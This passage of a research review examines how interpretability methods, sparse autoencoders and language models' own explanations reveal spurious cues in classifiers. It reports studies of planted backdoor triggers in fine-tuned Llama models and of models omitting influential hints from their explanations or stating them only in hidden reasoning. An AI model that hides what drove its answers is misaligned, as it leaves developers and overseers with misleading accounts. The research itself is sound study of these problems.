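To find out whether results on planted cues hold for ordinary text, researchers would have to rank the same explanation methods on planted and natural cues in the same models. Negation in MultiNLI would be a suitable natural cue, since UNMASK found evidence that both BERT and RoBERTa use it. Researchers could add sentence pairs with invented tokens to the training data, as Bastings and colleagues did, to get a classifier that uses both cues.

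Researchers could verify the planted cue with the usual accuracy checks. For negation, they would need to know whether it caused the classifier's prediction on each pair. They could select pairs that the classifier wrongly calls contradictions and keep those where removing the negation through rewording corrects the prediction without changing the true label. Using several different rewordings of each pair would reduce the risk that some other change was responsible. The rewordings should be fluent, because checking by deleting words would favor LIME and SHAP. Researchers could test for false alarms with patterns that BERT uses but RoBERTa apparently doesn't.

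Both cues would then have known positions, so precision and mean rank could be computed for both. Several training runs would be necessary, because a method that is no better than another still has a 1 in 32 chance of doing better in five runs out of five.

If the rankings differed, experimenters could change the planted cue one property at a time to find out why. They could replace the invented token with an ordinary word, then let it agree with the label in 80 percent of texts rather than all, then make it rarer. If the gradient norm's precision dropped after the first change, the likely cause would be what BERT learned about the word in pretraining, as the *GECOBench* results suggest. If it dropped only after the second, the likely cause would be competition from other evidence in the text. If the norm still outranked the other methods after all three changes, and on negation as well,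 the advice to use it for BERT would no longer depend on results from invented tokens.

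## Does looking inside the model reveal the cue better?

Attribution methods such as LIME and the gradient norm score words by how a classifier's output responds to them, without showing what happens inside the model. Two lines of research use the model's internal activations instead. One traces how a cue word's influence passes through the model to the prediction, and the other converts the activations into features that a person can inspect and judge.

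### Actors' names as planted cues

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) called invented tokens an extreme case and planted a cue closer to those in ordinary text. Their dataset, ActorCorr, consists of IMDB reviews cut to two sentences. They used a name tagger to find actors' names and replaced some of them with the name of one of two chosen actors, matching the gender. One actor signals a positive review and the other a negative one. In one version, the actors were Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage, chosen arbitrarily. Eshuijs et al. then trained GPT-2 to label the reviews.

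The names appeared in 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, or about 0.3 percent. (The paper once prints 0.03 percent, which doesn't match that count.) The table gives accuracy on test reviews, averaged over four models with different actors:

| Review | Positive actor | Original actor | Negative actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When the name contradicted the sentiment, accuracy fell by 33 points on average. The short texts probably strengthen the cue's effect, since two sentences contain little other evidence. Still, the effect is large for a cue far rarer than the tokens Bastings and colleagues invented.

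With names in 1 percent of the training reviews, the models misclassified almost every review whose sentiment contradicted the name. At 0.1 percent, the effect was smaller on average and differed between models. On negative reviews with the positive actor, accuracy fell by about 15 points in two of the four models and by less than 1 point in the other two. Researchers who plant a cue this weak therefore need to check its effect on each model before testing explanations.

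Eshuijs and colleagues also let the names appear under both labels. When the names had a frequency of 0.1 percent and 80 percent of an actor's reviews had the expected label, accuracy on contradicted reviews still fell by 4 points. The exact size of this drop is uncertain because the models differed so much at that frequency.

### Path patching

GPT-2 has 12 layers. In each, 12 attention heads move information between token positions, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the model computes its prediction from the total at the last position. Because that last step is linear apart from a normalization, anyone can calculate how strongly a single component's output $z$ favors one label over the other:

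$$LD(z) = z \cdot (w_A - w_B)$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the vectors with which the model scores the two labels, and $LD$ stands for logit difference. Path patching uses this quantity to find the components that carry the effect of the name. It takes three runs of the model:

1. Run it on a positive review that contains the negative actor, and record the logit difference of the final output.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same gender and number of tokens, and store what every component adds to the total.
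3. Run it on the first version again, but swap in the stored output of one component and let the change reach only a chosen later part of the model. Record how far the logit difference moves.

If the difference favors the negative label by 2.0 in the first run and by 0.8 in the third, that component passes on 1.2 of the name's effect along that path. Both texts are ordinary reviews with ordinary names, so the method avoids the broken sentences that deleting words produces.

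Eshuijs and colleagues first let the change reach only the final output. A few attention heads in the last two layers had by far the largest effects, especially head 2 in layer 11, followed by heads 10 and 6 in layer 10. They call these Label Heads. No MLP had much direct effect. When they then let the change reach only the Label Heads, the MLPs mattered most, especially the one in the first layer. They interpret this to mean that early MLPs add information about the actor to the vector at the name's position, and that the Label Heads use this information to push the prediction toward a label.

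To test this circuit, they took reviews with a random name and inserted only the activations that the negative actor's name would have caused along the circuit. In positive reviews, the actor's name lowered accuracy by 19.5 points and the inserted activations lowered it by 11.0, so the circuit reproduced 57 percent of the effect. In negative reviews, where the name raises accuracy, it reproduced 69 percent. The rest of the effect must come from outside the circuit, and some of it probably comes from the later MLPs, which the patching results also implicated.

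The important heads varied between models but were always in the last few layers. More components were involved when the names were rarer, which the researchers attribute to the model dedicating components to frequent cues. A simpler explanation may be that the models hardly learned the shortcut when the names were rarest. At the two lowest frequencies, 0.03 and 0.01 percent, the positive actor lowered accuracy on negative reviews by less than 2 points on average.

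The paper describes the Label Heads as making premature decisions that bypass the context. The vector at the name's position does contain information about the label, and it can't depend on later words because GPT-2 reads from left to right. But the same would be true of a sentiment word like "superb". The Label Heads also act at the last position, where information from the whole review is available. So the circuit shows how the name influences the prediction but doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate sentiment word.

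### Head-based Token Attribution

Path patching needs a comparison text that differs only in the cue, so somebody must already suspect the cue. Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which Eshuijs and colleagues built on these findings, does not. It runs the model once and keeps the set $\mathcal{H}$ of heads whose output at the last position favors either label by more than a threshold. The score for token $i$ is

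$$s_i = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \alpha^{h}_{i} \cdot LD(x_i W^{h})$$

where $\alpha^{h}_{i}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to position $i$, $x_i$ is the vector at that position when it enters the head's layer, and $W^{h}$ is the matrix that determines what the head would copy from it. If a head gives 60 percent of its attention to "Cage" and the copied information favors the negative label by 3, "Cage" gets 1.8 from that head. A word with equal attention but no information about the label gets 0. Plain attention weights would score the two words the same.

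They compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 positive reviews per model, each in one version with the negative actor and one with a random name. A good method should give the planted name a higher score than the random one. They measured this by ROC-AUC, here the chance that a planted name outscores a random one, and by Cohen's $d$, the distance between the two average scores in units of their typical spread:

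$$d = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

HTA and LIME did about equally well by ROC-AUC, and both beat integrated gradients. HTA had the higher Cohen's $d$, which matters to someone who has to choose a cutoff from few examples. It also takes much less compute than either, since it needs only one run of the model.

The comparison only measures whether a method scores planted names above random names, so it is narrower than precision among the top-ranked words. If a method always gave planted names 0.2, random names 0.1 and the word "terrible" 1.0, its ROC-AUC would be perfect, but a developer reading the highlights would see "terrible" first. The comparison also omits the gradient norm, which had done best on BERT, so it doesn't show that reading attention heads beats the best method that uses only the output.

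Some evidence comes from reviews without planted names. In one that ends with "Rating: 4/10", HTA ranked "10" first, while LIME ranked "vampire" first and integrated gradients ranked "annoy" first. But nobody changed the rating to test whether this model relied on it, so LIME's ranking may be correct. In another review, which blames "this terrible flick" on the director, HTA ranked "director" first and LIME ranked "terrible" first.

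The second example may reflect a weakness that Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge. HTA scores positions, and the vector at a position can contain information from earlier words. A full stop could get the top score because its vector encodes the model's assessment of the whole sentence. "Director" comes after "terrible", so its score may partly reflect that earlier word. Attention in the beer-review classifiers probably had the same weakness.

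Switching the heads off worked well in the one model they report. These are its accuracies before and after:

| Review | Actor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | Negative | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative | Original | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | Positive | 31.6% | 61.8% |

The intervention reduced the average drop caused by a contradicting name from 30 points to 6 and barely changed accuracy on the original reviews. The negative actor's name lost nearly all its influence, but the positive actor's name still caused an 11-point drop. The intervention removed more of the effect than the circuit had reproduced, probably because it blocks everything that reaches the prediction through these heads, including the contributions of later MLPs.

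### SHIFT: judging features instead of words

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few feature directions:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

The number $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, and it is zero for most features at any one token. The vector $b$ is constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. People work out what a feature represents by reading texts that activate it.

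In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to repair a classifier. The classifier used the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to tell whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did, and no example could show which of the two the classifier was meant to learn.

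The SHIFT method first estimates how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's output. A person then inspects the most influential features and decides which are irrelevant to the task. Setting those to zero gives the corrected classifier, which can optionally be retrained on the same biased data. The table shows accuracy on balanced data, where 50 percent for gender means that the predictions no longer reveal it. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier is least accurate.

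| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

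The person's choices did as well on profession as choices made with gender labels, and better on the worst group. Individual neurons did much worse even with the labels, so the result depends on the rewriting into features. Marks and colleagues say SHIFT works "even without knowing what those signals are in advance", and unlike TCAV, the procedure doesn't require anyone to name the cue. But the researchers had created the confound themselves, so a stronger test would give the features to a judge who had never heard of it. Gender is also easy to recognize as irrelevant to a profession. A judge would find it harder to decide whether a feature for typed scores in film reviews is irrelevant.

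The first step of SHIFT, which produces the list of features that the person sees, is itself a form of attribution and can fail. Calculating every feature's effect exactly would take too long, so Marks and colleagues approximate it with integrated gradients, applied to features instead of words. A simpler version, equivalent to gradient times input with the sign reversed, underestimated effects in the early layers.

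Explanations based on autoencoder features add up each feature's effect over all the tokens in a text, which could help with cues that word highlights miss. In the earlier example of Shakespearean reviews, the style decided the prediction, but its effect was spread over so many words that none stood out. If a single feature represented the style, it would rank first. This would only work if the autoencoder had learned such a feature, and the biographies test only gender, not style.

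An autoencoder can also miss a cue. In Pythia-70M, the unexplained part $\varepsilon$ accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations, and a cue represented only in that part would have no feature to inspect. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trains specialized autoencoders for rare concepts and reports a gain of 1.7 percent in profession accuracy when SHIFT uses them. However, that test selected features by their effect on gender accuracy in balanced data instead of using human judgment, and SHIFT was designed to work without such data.

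### The automated score and what it leaves out

Human judgment is too slow for comparing hundreds of autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, first replaced the person with a language model, then found a way to do without a judge. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations, to predict the spurious label, such as gender. They then rank each feature $a$ by

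$$I(a) = (d_a \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}})$$

where $d_a$ is the feature's direction, $P$ the weights of the probe, and the last factor the difference in the feature's average strength between the two genders. A feature that is equally active for both gets zero. The top features are set to zero in the biased classifier, and the score is

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

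The three accuracies are for the classifier after the removal, the same classifier before it, and a classifier trained directly on the intended label. If the removal raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.76, and the classifier trained on the intended label reaches 0.92, the score is $0.16/0.32 = 0.5$, so the removal achieved half of the possible improvement. By the same formula, the human version of SHIFT in the table above scores 0.86 without retraining.

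This change makes it a different test, because the ranking uses the gender labels and the cue is therefore given from the start. The test measures whether an autoencoder keeps gender separate from profession, but it can't show whether anyone would have discovered that the classifier used gender. To support dropping the judge, Karvonen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between scores with and without the language model's filter. This means the filter hardly changes which autoencoders do well, but the correlation doesn't measure how often a judge without the labels would find the cue.

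The same experiments show again that a cue in the data need not become a shortcut. These are accuracies on balanced data before the removal and after the best one:

| Model and professions | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor or nurse | 77% → 52% | 72% → 91% |
| Pythia-70M, architect or journalist | 86% → 53% | 63% → 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor or nurse | 64% → 83% | 86% → 65% |
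| Gemma-2-2B, architect or journalist | 69% → 94% | 80% → 55% |

The classifiers built on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, relied mostly on profession, although gender predicted the label equally well. The researchers therefore reversed the task and removed profession to improve the classification of gender. They also used smaller batches so that the Gemma classifier would learn both signals, having found that large batches left it almost insensitive to gender. These choices are reasonable for comparing autoencoders, but they mean the test is no longer a realistic case of debugging.

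### SAEBench and its successors

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes this score, called Spurious Correlation Removal, among the eight measures it applies to over 200 autoencoders. The main results come from removing 20 features, few enough for a person to inspect. On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka design, which learns general and specific features at the same time, scored best, and the original design scored worst. The Matryoshka design had no such advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M.

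Most designs got worse at the task as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, even though larger autoencoders reproduce the activations better. Karvonen and colleagues suspect this happens because general features split into narrow ones. A large autoencoder might have separate features for "she", women's first names and "actress" where a small one has a single feature for women, so removing 20 features would leave others in place. A developer who reads features to find a cue would face the same problem, because each narrow feature would look less important than the general one.

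Later researchers have used the score to promote new training methods, with modest results. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined eight autoencoders, each trained on what the previous ones had failed to reproduce. On four pairs of professions with Pythia-70M, the ensemble scored between 0.013 and 0.066, compared with 0.006 to 0.047 for a single autoencoder of the same total size. It came first on every pair but never achieved more than 7 percent of the possible improvement. In the 2024 experiments on the same model, the best autoencoder available had raised profession accuracy from 72 to 91 percent. Gadgil and colleagues used the original autoencoder design and removed only 20 features, which may account for much of the gap. The score depends heavily on choices unrelated to the classifier under study.

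*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) ties the direction that detects each feature to the direction that writes it back. On Pythia-160M, this improved the score across the whole range. On Gemma-2-2B, standard training was slightly ahead up to about 110 active features per token, and the new method was ahead beyond that. *SAEBench* recommends 50 to 150 active features as a compromise, so neither method is clearly better in the range people would normally use.

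### Linear probes and other simple baselines

Once somebody has labels for the cue, there are simpler ways to deal with it. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 93.0 percent in the SHIFT experiment, as good as SHIFT with retraining and without any features to inspect. Another option is to train a linear probe for gender and erase its direction $u$, a vector of length 1, from every activation:

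$$x' = x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

Karvonen and colleagues discuss more refined versions of this idea and say they are not trying to outperform them. *SAEBench* acknowledges that baselines beat sparse autoencoders on several of its tasks. The case for autoencoders therefore rests on cues that nobody has labels for, which the automated score doesn't test.

A successful gender probe shows that gender can be recovered from the activations, but it doesn't show that the classifier relies on gender. In a comparison within *SAEBench*, linear probes were 94 percent accurate on the activations of a trained Pythia-1B and 84 percent accurate on those of a copy with random weights. Even an untrained network's activations retain enough information about the words in a text for a probe to use.

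The random copy also gives reason to be cautious about features that look meaningful. Autoencoders trained on it scored far worse at removing spurious cues than those trained on the trained model, as expected. But their features scored only slightly worse when a language model tried to describe them and predict what would activate them. Like a sensible-looking highlight, a feature that is easy to describe is only plausible, and testing whether the classifier uses it requires an intervention.

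*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces interventions with regression. Its method, CircuitLasso, predicts the label from the features with a linear formula and a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The paper reports accuracy comparable to existing methods with much less computation, on a task where a classifier has to cope with a change in the data. This makes larger models practical to study, but regression finds correlations. When gender and profession always coincide in the data, the penalty can keep the features for one and drop those for the other, regardless of which the classifier actually uses.

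### Searching the features without a suspect

A developer who has an ordinary text classifier and doesn't suspect a particular cue needs some way to choose among thousands of features. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool for this called SAEfarer. Their example is a BERT classifier that sorts news articles into four topics, with an autoencoder of 6,144 features, of which 8 are active at each token. For every feature, the tool collects the articles that activate it and counts the classifier's correct and incorrect predictions on them. The user can then find, for example, the features whose articles the classifier most often labels as business when they are about technology.

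Ranking features by errors doesn't require anyone to name a cue, but it works only if the cue causes errors in the available texts. In the biographies, where every nurse was a woman, a classifier that used only gender would make no mistakes on data of the same kind, so its gender features would never appear on the error list. Ranking by predictions would list them alongside legitimate features for nursing, and the developer would have to tell them apart, as in SHIFT. The ranking also shows only a correlation, so she would still need to remove a suspicious feature and check whether the predictions change.

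Kerrigan and colleagues gave five doctoral students who work on interpretability 30 minutes each to explore the news classifier with the tool. The students found the rankings useful, but some doubted the autoencoder because they couldn't interpret certain features or reproduce their behavior with their own texts. They also asked to see whole articles instead of snippets. When a feature had a high error rate, the few words around the active token often weren't enough to tell whether the classifier was wrong or the article had the wrong label.

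## Do language models mention the cue when they explain themselves?

Reading a model's internal features takes expertise and access to its activations. With a large language model, a developer can instead ask why it chose a label, because such models classify text from instructions in a prompt and reply in ordinary language. The written reason could mention a cue that isn't in any single word, such as the overlap between two sentences, but it can also be plausible without being faithful to how the model chose the label.

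In the standard test, researchers add a misleading cue to the prompt, compare the answer with the one for the unmodified prompt to see whether the cue changed it, and check whether the explanation mentions the cue. The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin and colleagues found that cues could change a model's prediction without being mentioned in its step-by-step reasoning. Most later evidence comes from question answering, but a few studies used text classifiers with planted cues.

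### Planted cues in text classifiers

In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on film reviews and tweets, some of which contained a planted cue that determined the label, such as the word "random" at the end of the text or the sentence "Practice makes better." On SST2, models trained with these cues still labeled at least 96 percent of ordinary reviews correctly, and the cue produced its label at least 95 percent of the time. The researchers then had the models explain their labels by completing sentences such as "The sentiment of the above movie review is positive because". The models named the cue in their explanations for only about 17 percent of the texts that contained it. For a review calling a film "unflinchingly bleak and desperate", one explanation attributed a positive connotation to the planted cue "##", and another to the word "unflinchingly".

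GPT-4o rated the explanations as much less clear and coherent when the text contained the cue, and Ge and colleagues suggest that poor explanations could help detect planted cues. In their example, however, the cue overrode the review's wording, so the model had to justify a label that the review contradicts. If a cue agrees with the wording, the explanation can cite real praise and will probably look fine.

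Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tested whether models can state the simple rules they classify by, such as whether a string of five words contains "lizard". They fine-tuned GPT-3 until it followed ten rules with over 90 percent accuracy, even on inputs altered to expose a different rule, and then asked it to state the rule. It failed in all 200 cases. After training on correct statements of other rules, it still never succeeded on seven of the ten. GPT-4, without fine-tuning, stated the rule correctly 72 percent of the time for the three rules it followed best. But its prompt contained labeled examples, so it could have worked out the rule from those, as a person might. A classifier that learned a shortcut in training has no such examples in its prompt. These models also date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are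 weak evidence about current models.

### Inserted words and false mentions

A related test inserts a word into the text. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova and colleagues, 2023) counts an explanation as unfaithful if the word changes the prediction but the explanation does not mention it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) applies versions of this test to 75 models on natural language inference and two commonsense tasks. In one example, the premise describes a man sweeping the ground and a person entering a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8 percent. When "greyish" was added to describe the building, the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8 percent and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

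A model can pass the original test by repeating the whole input in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count mentions of words that made no difference, and measure the correlation between mentioning a word and being influenced by it. This correlation depends heavily on how often the inserted words change the prediction. Suppose explanations mention 80 percent of the words that changed the prediction and 20 percent of those that didn't. If half of all insertions change the prediction, the correlation is 0.6. On one of the commonsense tasks, only 1.4 percent of insertions changed Qwen's prediction. With the same mention rates, the correlation there would be 0.17.

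Within each family, larger models did better. Siegel and colleagues caution that on commonsense tasks, an accurate model's real reasons are probably also the ones people find plausible. When a model relies on a shortcut, its real reasons differ from the plausible ones. The inserted words are also often relevant to the label. In another example, inserting "exultantly" changed a prediction from neutral to contradiction. The explanation passed because it included the word, although it did not state that the word had changed the prediction.

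*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar trend with model size in a test where the model edits a text to change its own label. On natural language inference, faithfulness rose with size among Llama models, from 0.20 to 0.89. But a model that labeled a film review by the score typed in it could still pass such a test by rewriting the review's praise as criticism.

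### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often called thinking, before their final answer, and they can mention a cue in either place. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases, across 12 open-weight models, in which a misleading hint influenced the model. The model acknowledged the hint only in its thinking in 55.4 percent of cases, only in its answer in 0.5 percent, in both in about 32 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. The gap between thinking and answers can be far wider for individual models. In Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in its thinking 93 percent of the time and never in its answers. Young obtained those figures by counting keywords, so they are only a rough guide.

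*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Sampling the reasoning several times raised the chance that at least one sample mentioned a professor's opinion, but it hardly helped with hints hidden in metadata or marked by black squares. Some increase is expected, because a model that mentions a hint 20 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in eight samples. Whether an explanation that omits the cue is incomplete or unfaithful, a developer who reads only that explanation won't learn about the cue from it.

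In all these tests, the researchers already know the cue. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents a method that looks for unknown cues in hiring, loan and university admission decisions, somewhat as Ravuru and Srivastava do for text classifiers. The paper reports concepts that significantly affect the decision but are largely absent from the model's reasoning. According to Siegel and colleagues' summary, these included gender, race, Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing. A model's written reasoning can therefore miss a diffuse cue such as style, as word highlights do.

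### Omissions and false attributions

The most complete test so far is by Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, who count both kinds of error and compare answers with and without the cue several times. Their cue is a piece of added information that points to a known answer $a_s$, for example a user's remark "I think the answer is $X$, but I'm really not sure." They record the model's answer $a$ with the cue, then ask the same question four times without it and count how many of the four answers match $a_s$. With $c$ for that count, the influence of the cue is

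$$
\text{influence} =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } a \text{ matches } a_s \text{ and } c \leq 1 \\
0 & \text{if } a \text{ does not match } a_s \text{ or } c \geq 3 \\
\text{unscored} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

In one case, the question was which character Patrick Duffy played in "Dallas". Without a suggestion, the model answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times. When the user suggested J.R. Ewing, it gave that answer instead, so the suggestion influenced its answer.

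The prompt also asks the model to end with a line naming any supplied information that its answer depends on, or "none". The omission rate is the share of influential cues that this line leaves out. The false-attribution rate is the share of non-influential cues that it names. Balanced accuracy is one minus their mean:

$$
\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{omission rate} + \text{false-attribution rate}}{2}
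$$

A model that always writes "none" scores 0.50 because it makes every possible omission but no false attributions. A model that always names the cue also scores 0.50.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, each with a correct and a wrong suggestion. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Omission rate | False-attribution rate | Balanced accuracy | Influential cases |
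|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 23% | 0.66 | 270 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 83% | 4% | 0.56 | 207 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 2% | 0.54 | 126 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 65% | 0.53 | 282 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 1% | 0.53 | 225 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 0% | 0.50 | 184 |

In their explanations, nine of the eleven models omitted at least 69 percent of the suggestions that had influenced them. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, mentioned influential suggestions more often, but they also cited many more suggestions that had not influenced them. Attribution maps make the same error when they mark a cue the model ignores. A test that counted only omissions would have ranked GPT-5 mini first.

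A score on one kind of cue doesn't carry over to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.96, based on 40 influential cases, when the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) contained the answer as an answer key for grading.

### Training models to name the cue

Zhou, Sang and colleagues then trained four open models with a method they call CREDIT. Each model first answers questions with a cue present. The four answers without the cue show whether it was influential, and the researchers rewrite only the last line of the response to match. Fine-tuning on the corrected responses requires no human labels. The training cues were user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI system. These are the results for user suggestions on 105 new trivia questions:

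| Model | Omission rate | False-attribution rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% | 0.49 → 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% | 0.80 → 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% | 0.60 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% | 0.62 → 0.85 |

After Qwen3-8B was trained to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, its reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its final line stayed at 0.50. The gap between thinking and answer that Young measured therefore persisted after this training.

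The scores in the table overstate what the models learned. Naming the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scores between 0.76 and 0.89 on the question sets, because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. Anyone can apply that rule without an explanation. On the harder cases, where the answer agrees with the suggestion, the rule scores 0.50 by construction, while CREDIT scored between 0.69 and 0.82 across the three main models and the question sets. So the training did teach the models something that users couldn't see for themselves.

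The next table shows how Qwen3-8B did on other kinds of cue after training on user suggestions alone and after the full training:

| Cue | In the full training | Untrained | Suggestions only | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggestion | Yes | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Search result | Yes | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | Yes | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Answer in the question's metadata | No | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
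| User's claimed expertise | No | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt | No | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on one kind of cue made the model worse at reporting search results. Training on four kinds helped with two new ones, metadata and claimed expertise, but not with notes in the system prompt. Rephrasing the cues shrank those gains to 0.04 and 0.08, respectively.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models partly on natural language inference, a task closer to the classifiers in this field, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They inserted a random word into the input and used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that mentioned the word if and only if it had changed the answer. The correlation between mention and influence rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. If half the words are influential,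 a correlation of 0.54 means that mentions predict influence with a balanced accuracy of at most 0.77. When the cue was a biased remark such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the Llama model trained on random words reached a correlation of only 0.18, and the Qwen model showed no transfer. Cheah and colleagues measured influence only once, before training, so part of the gain may come from the model's answers changing to match those labels.

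These results make it doubtful that a model trained to report some cues would also report a shortcut nobody had thought of. Training could make the problem harder for developers to notice, because they are more likely to trust a line reading "none" when the model's reports are often correct. Zhou, Sang and colleagues examined 50 omissions by their trained Qwen3-8B, and in 32 of them the model had presented an answer taken from the cue as its own knowledge.

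### What question answering leaves open

In question answering, the cue is usually separate from the question and states an answer outright, so an experimenter can delete "I think the answer is $X$" and leave the question intact. In text classification, the cue is often part of the text, such as an actor's name or a negation word, and the model learned its link to the label from training data that isn't in the prompt. The explanation would have to report a learned association, which is harder than pointing to a sentence in the prompt. Ge and colleagues tested this kind of cue, but they didn't report false attributions, and their models are two years old.

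Researchers could easily adapt the method of Zhou, Sang and colleagues by fine-tuning a current language model on the film reviews of Eshuijs and colleagues, in which two actors' names signal the label. They could replace the actor's name with a random one to see whether the prediction changes, then count how often the model's explanation mentions the actor when the prediction changes and when it doesn't. Scoring the same reviews with the gradient norm or LIME would show which kind of explanation identifies the name more often.

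### Written reasons and word highlights

The main advantage of a written reason is that it can describe a pattern. "I chose entailment because the sentences share most of their words" would immediately alert a developer to the word overlap, which highlights on "manager" and "secretary" can't show. A written reason can also state that a word is missing or that a cue made no difference, whereas a ranking of words by importance always has a word at the top.

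Unlike a highlight, which is calculated from the classifier's own behavior, a written reason is a second prediction about what influenced the first, and it can be wrong in ways that no formula reveals. Asking for a reason can also affect the label. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper that doubts that such reasons come from introspection, notes that asking for an explanation can lower a model's accuracy. A developer who asks for explanations may therefore be studying a slightly different classifier from the one she uses.

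*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) combines the two approaches by training models on one-word explanations derived from a feature attribution method. Faithfulness improved on nearly all the classification tasks and styles of explanation tested. However, a model trained this way may learn the attribution method's mistakes, and it doesn't learn to describe patterns from one-word targets.

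As with highlights, changing the text is the more reliable check on a suspected cue. According to Zhou, Sang and colleagues, a single answer generated without the suggestion reproduces their influence labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this estimate is optimistic because that answer was one of the four used to make the labels. Their trained models' own reports of influence scored 0.79 to 0.90.

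## Do people find the cue when shown the explanation?

An explanation can identify the right cue and still be useless if its reader draws the wrong conclusion from it. People did poorly in two studies described earlier. Without a warning, none of the groups in Adebayo and colleagues' study rejected the shortcut model, and the students in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' study found fewer than half of the planted cues even with the best explanations. Most other experiments on how people use explanations of text classifiers measure something else, such as how well people do the classifier's task or predict its output, so they give only indirect evidence about whether people find cues.

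### Judging hotel reviews with a classifier's help

People are bad at recognizing fabricated hotel reviews, so a classifier could help them a lot. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used 800 genuine reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 that crowd workers had made up. Their classifier labeled 87 percent of the test reviews correctly. It was linear, so it added up one weight per word, and the highlights showed the ten words with the largest weights. There is therefore little doubt that these explanations are faithful to the classifier, and the experiment mostly tests how people use them.

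Each condition had 80 participants, recruited online. They practiced on three reviews, then judged 20 more, with a bonus for each correct answer.

| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two similar training reviews | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and highlights | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and a statement that the classifier is 87 percent accurate | 74.6% |

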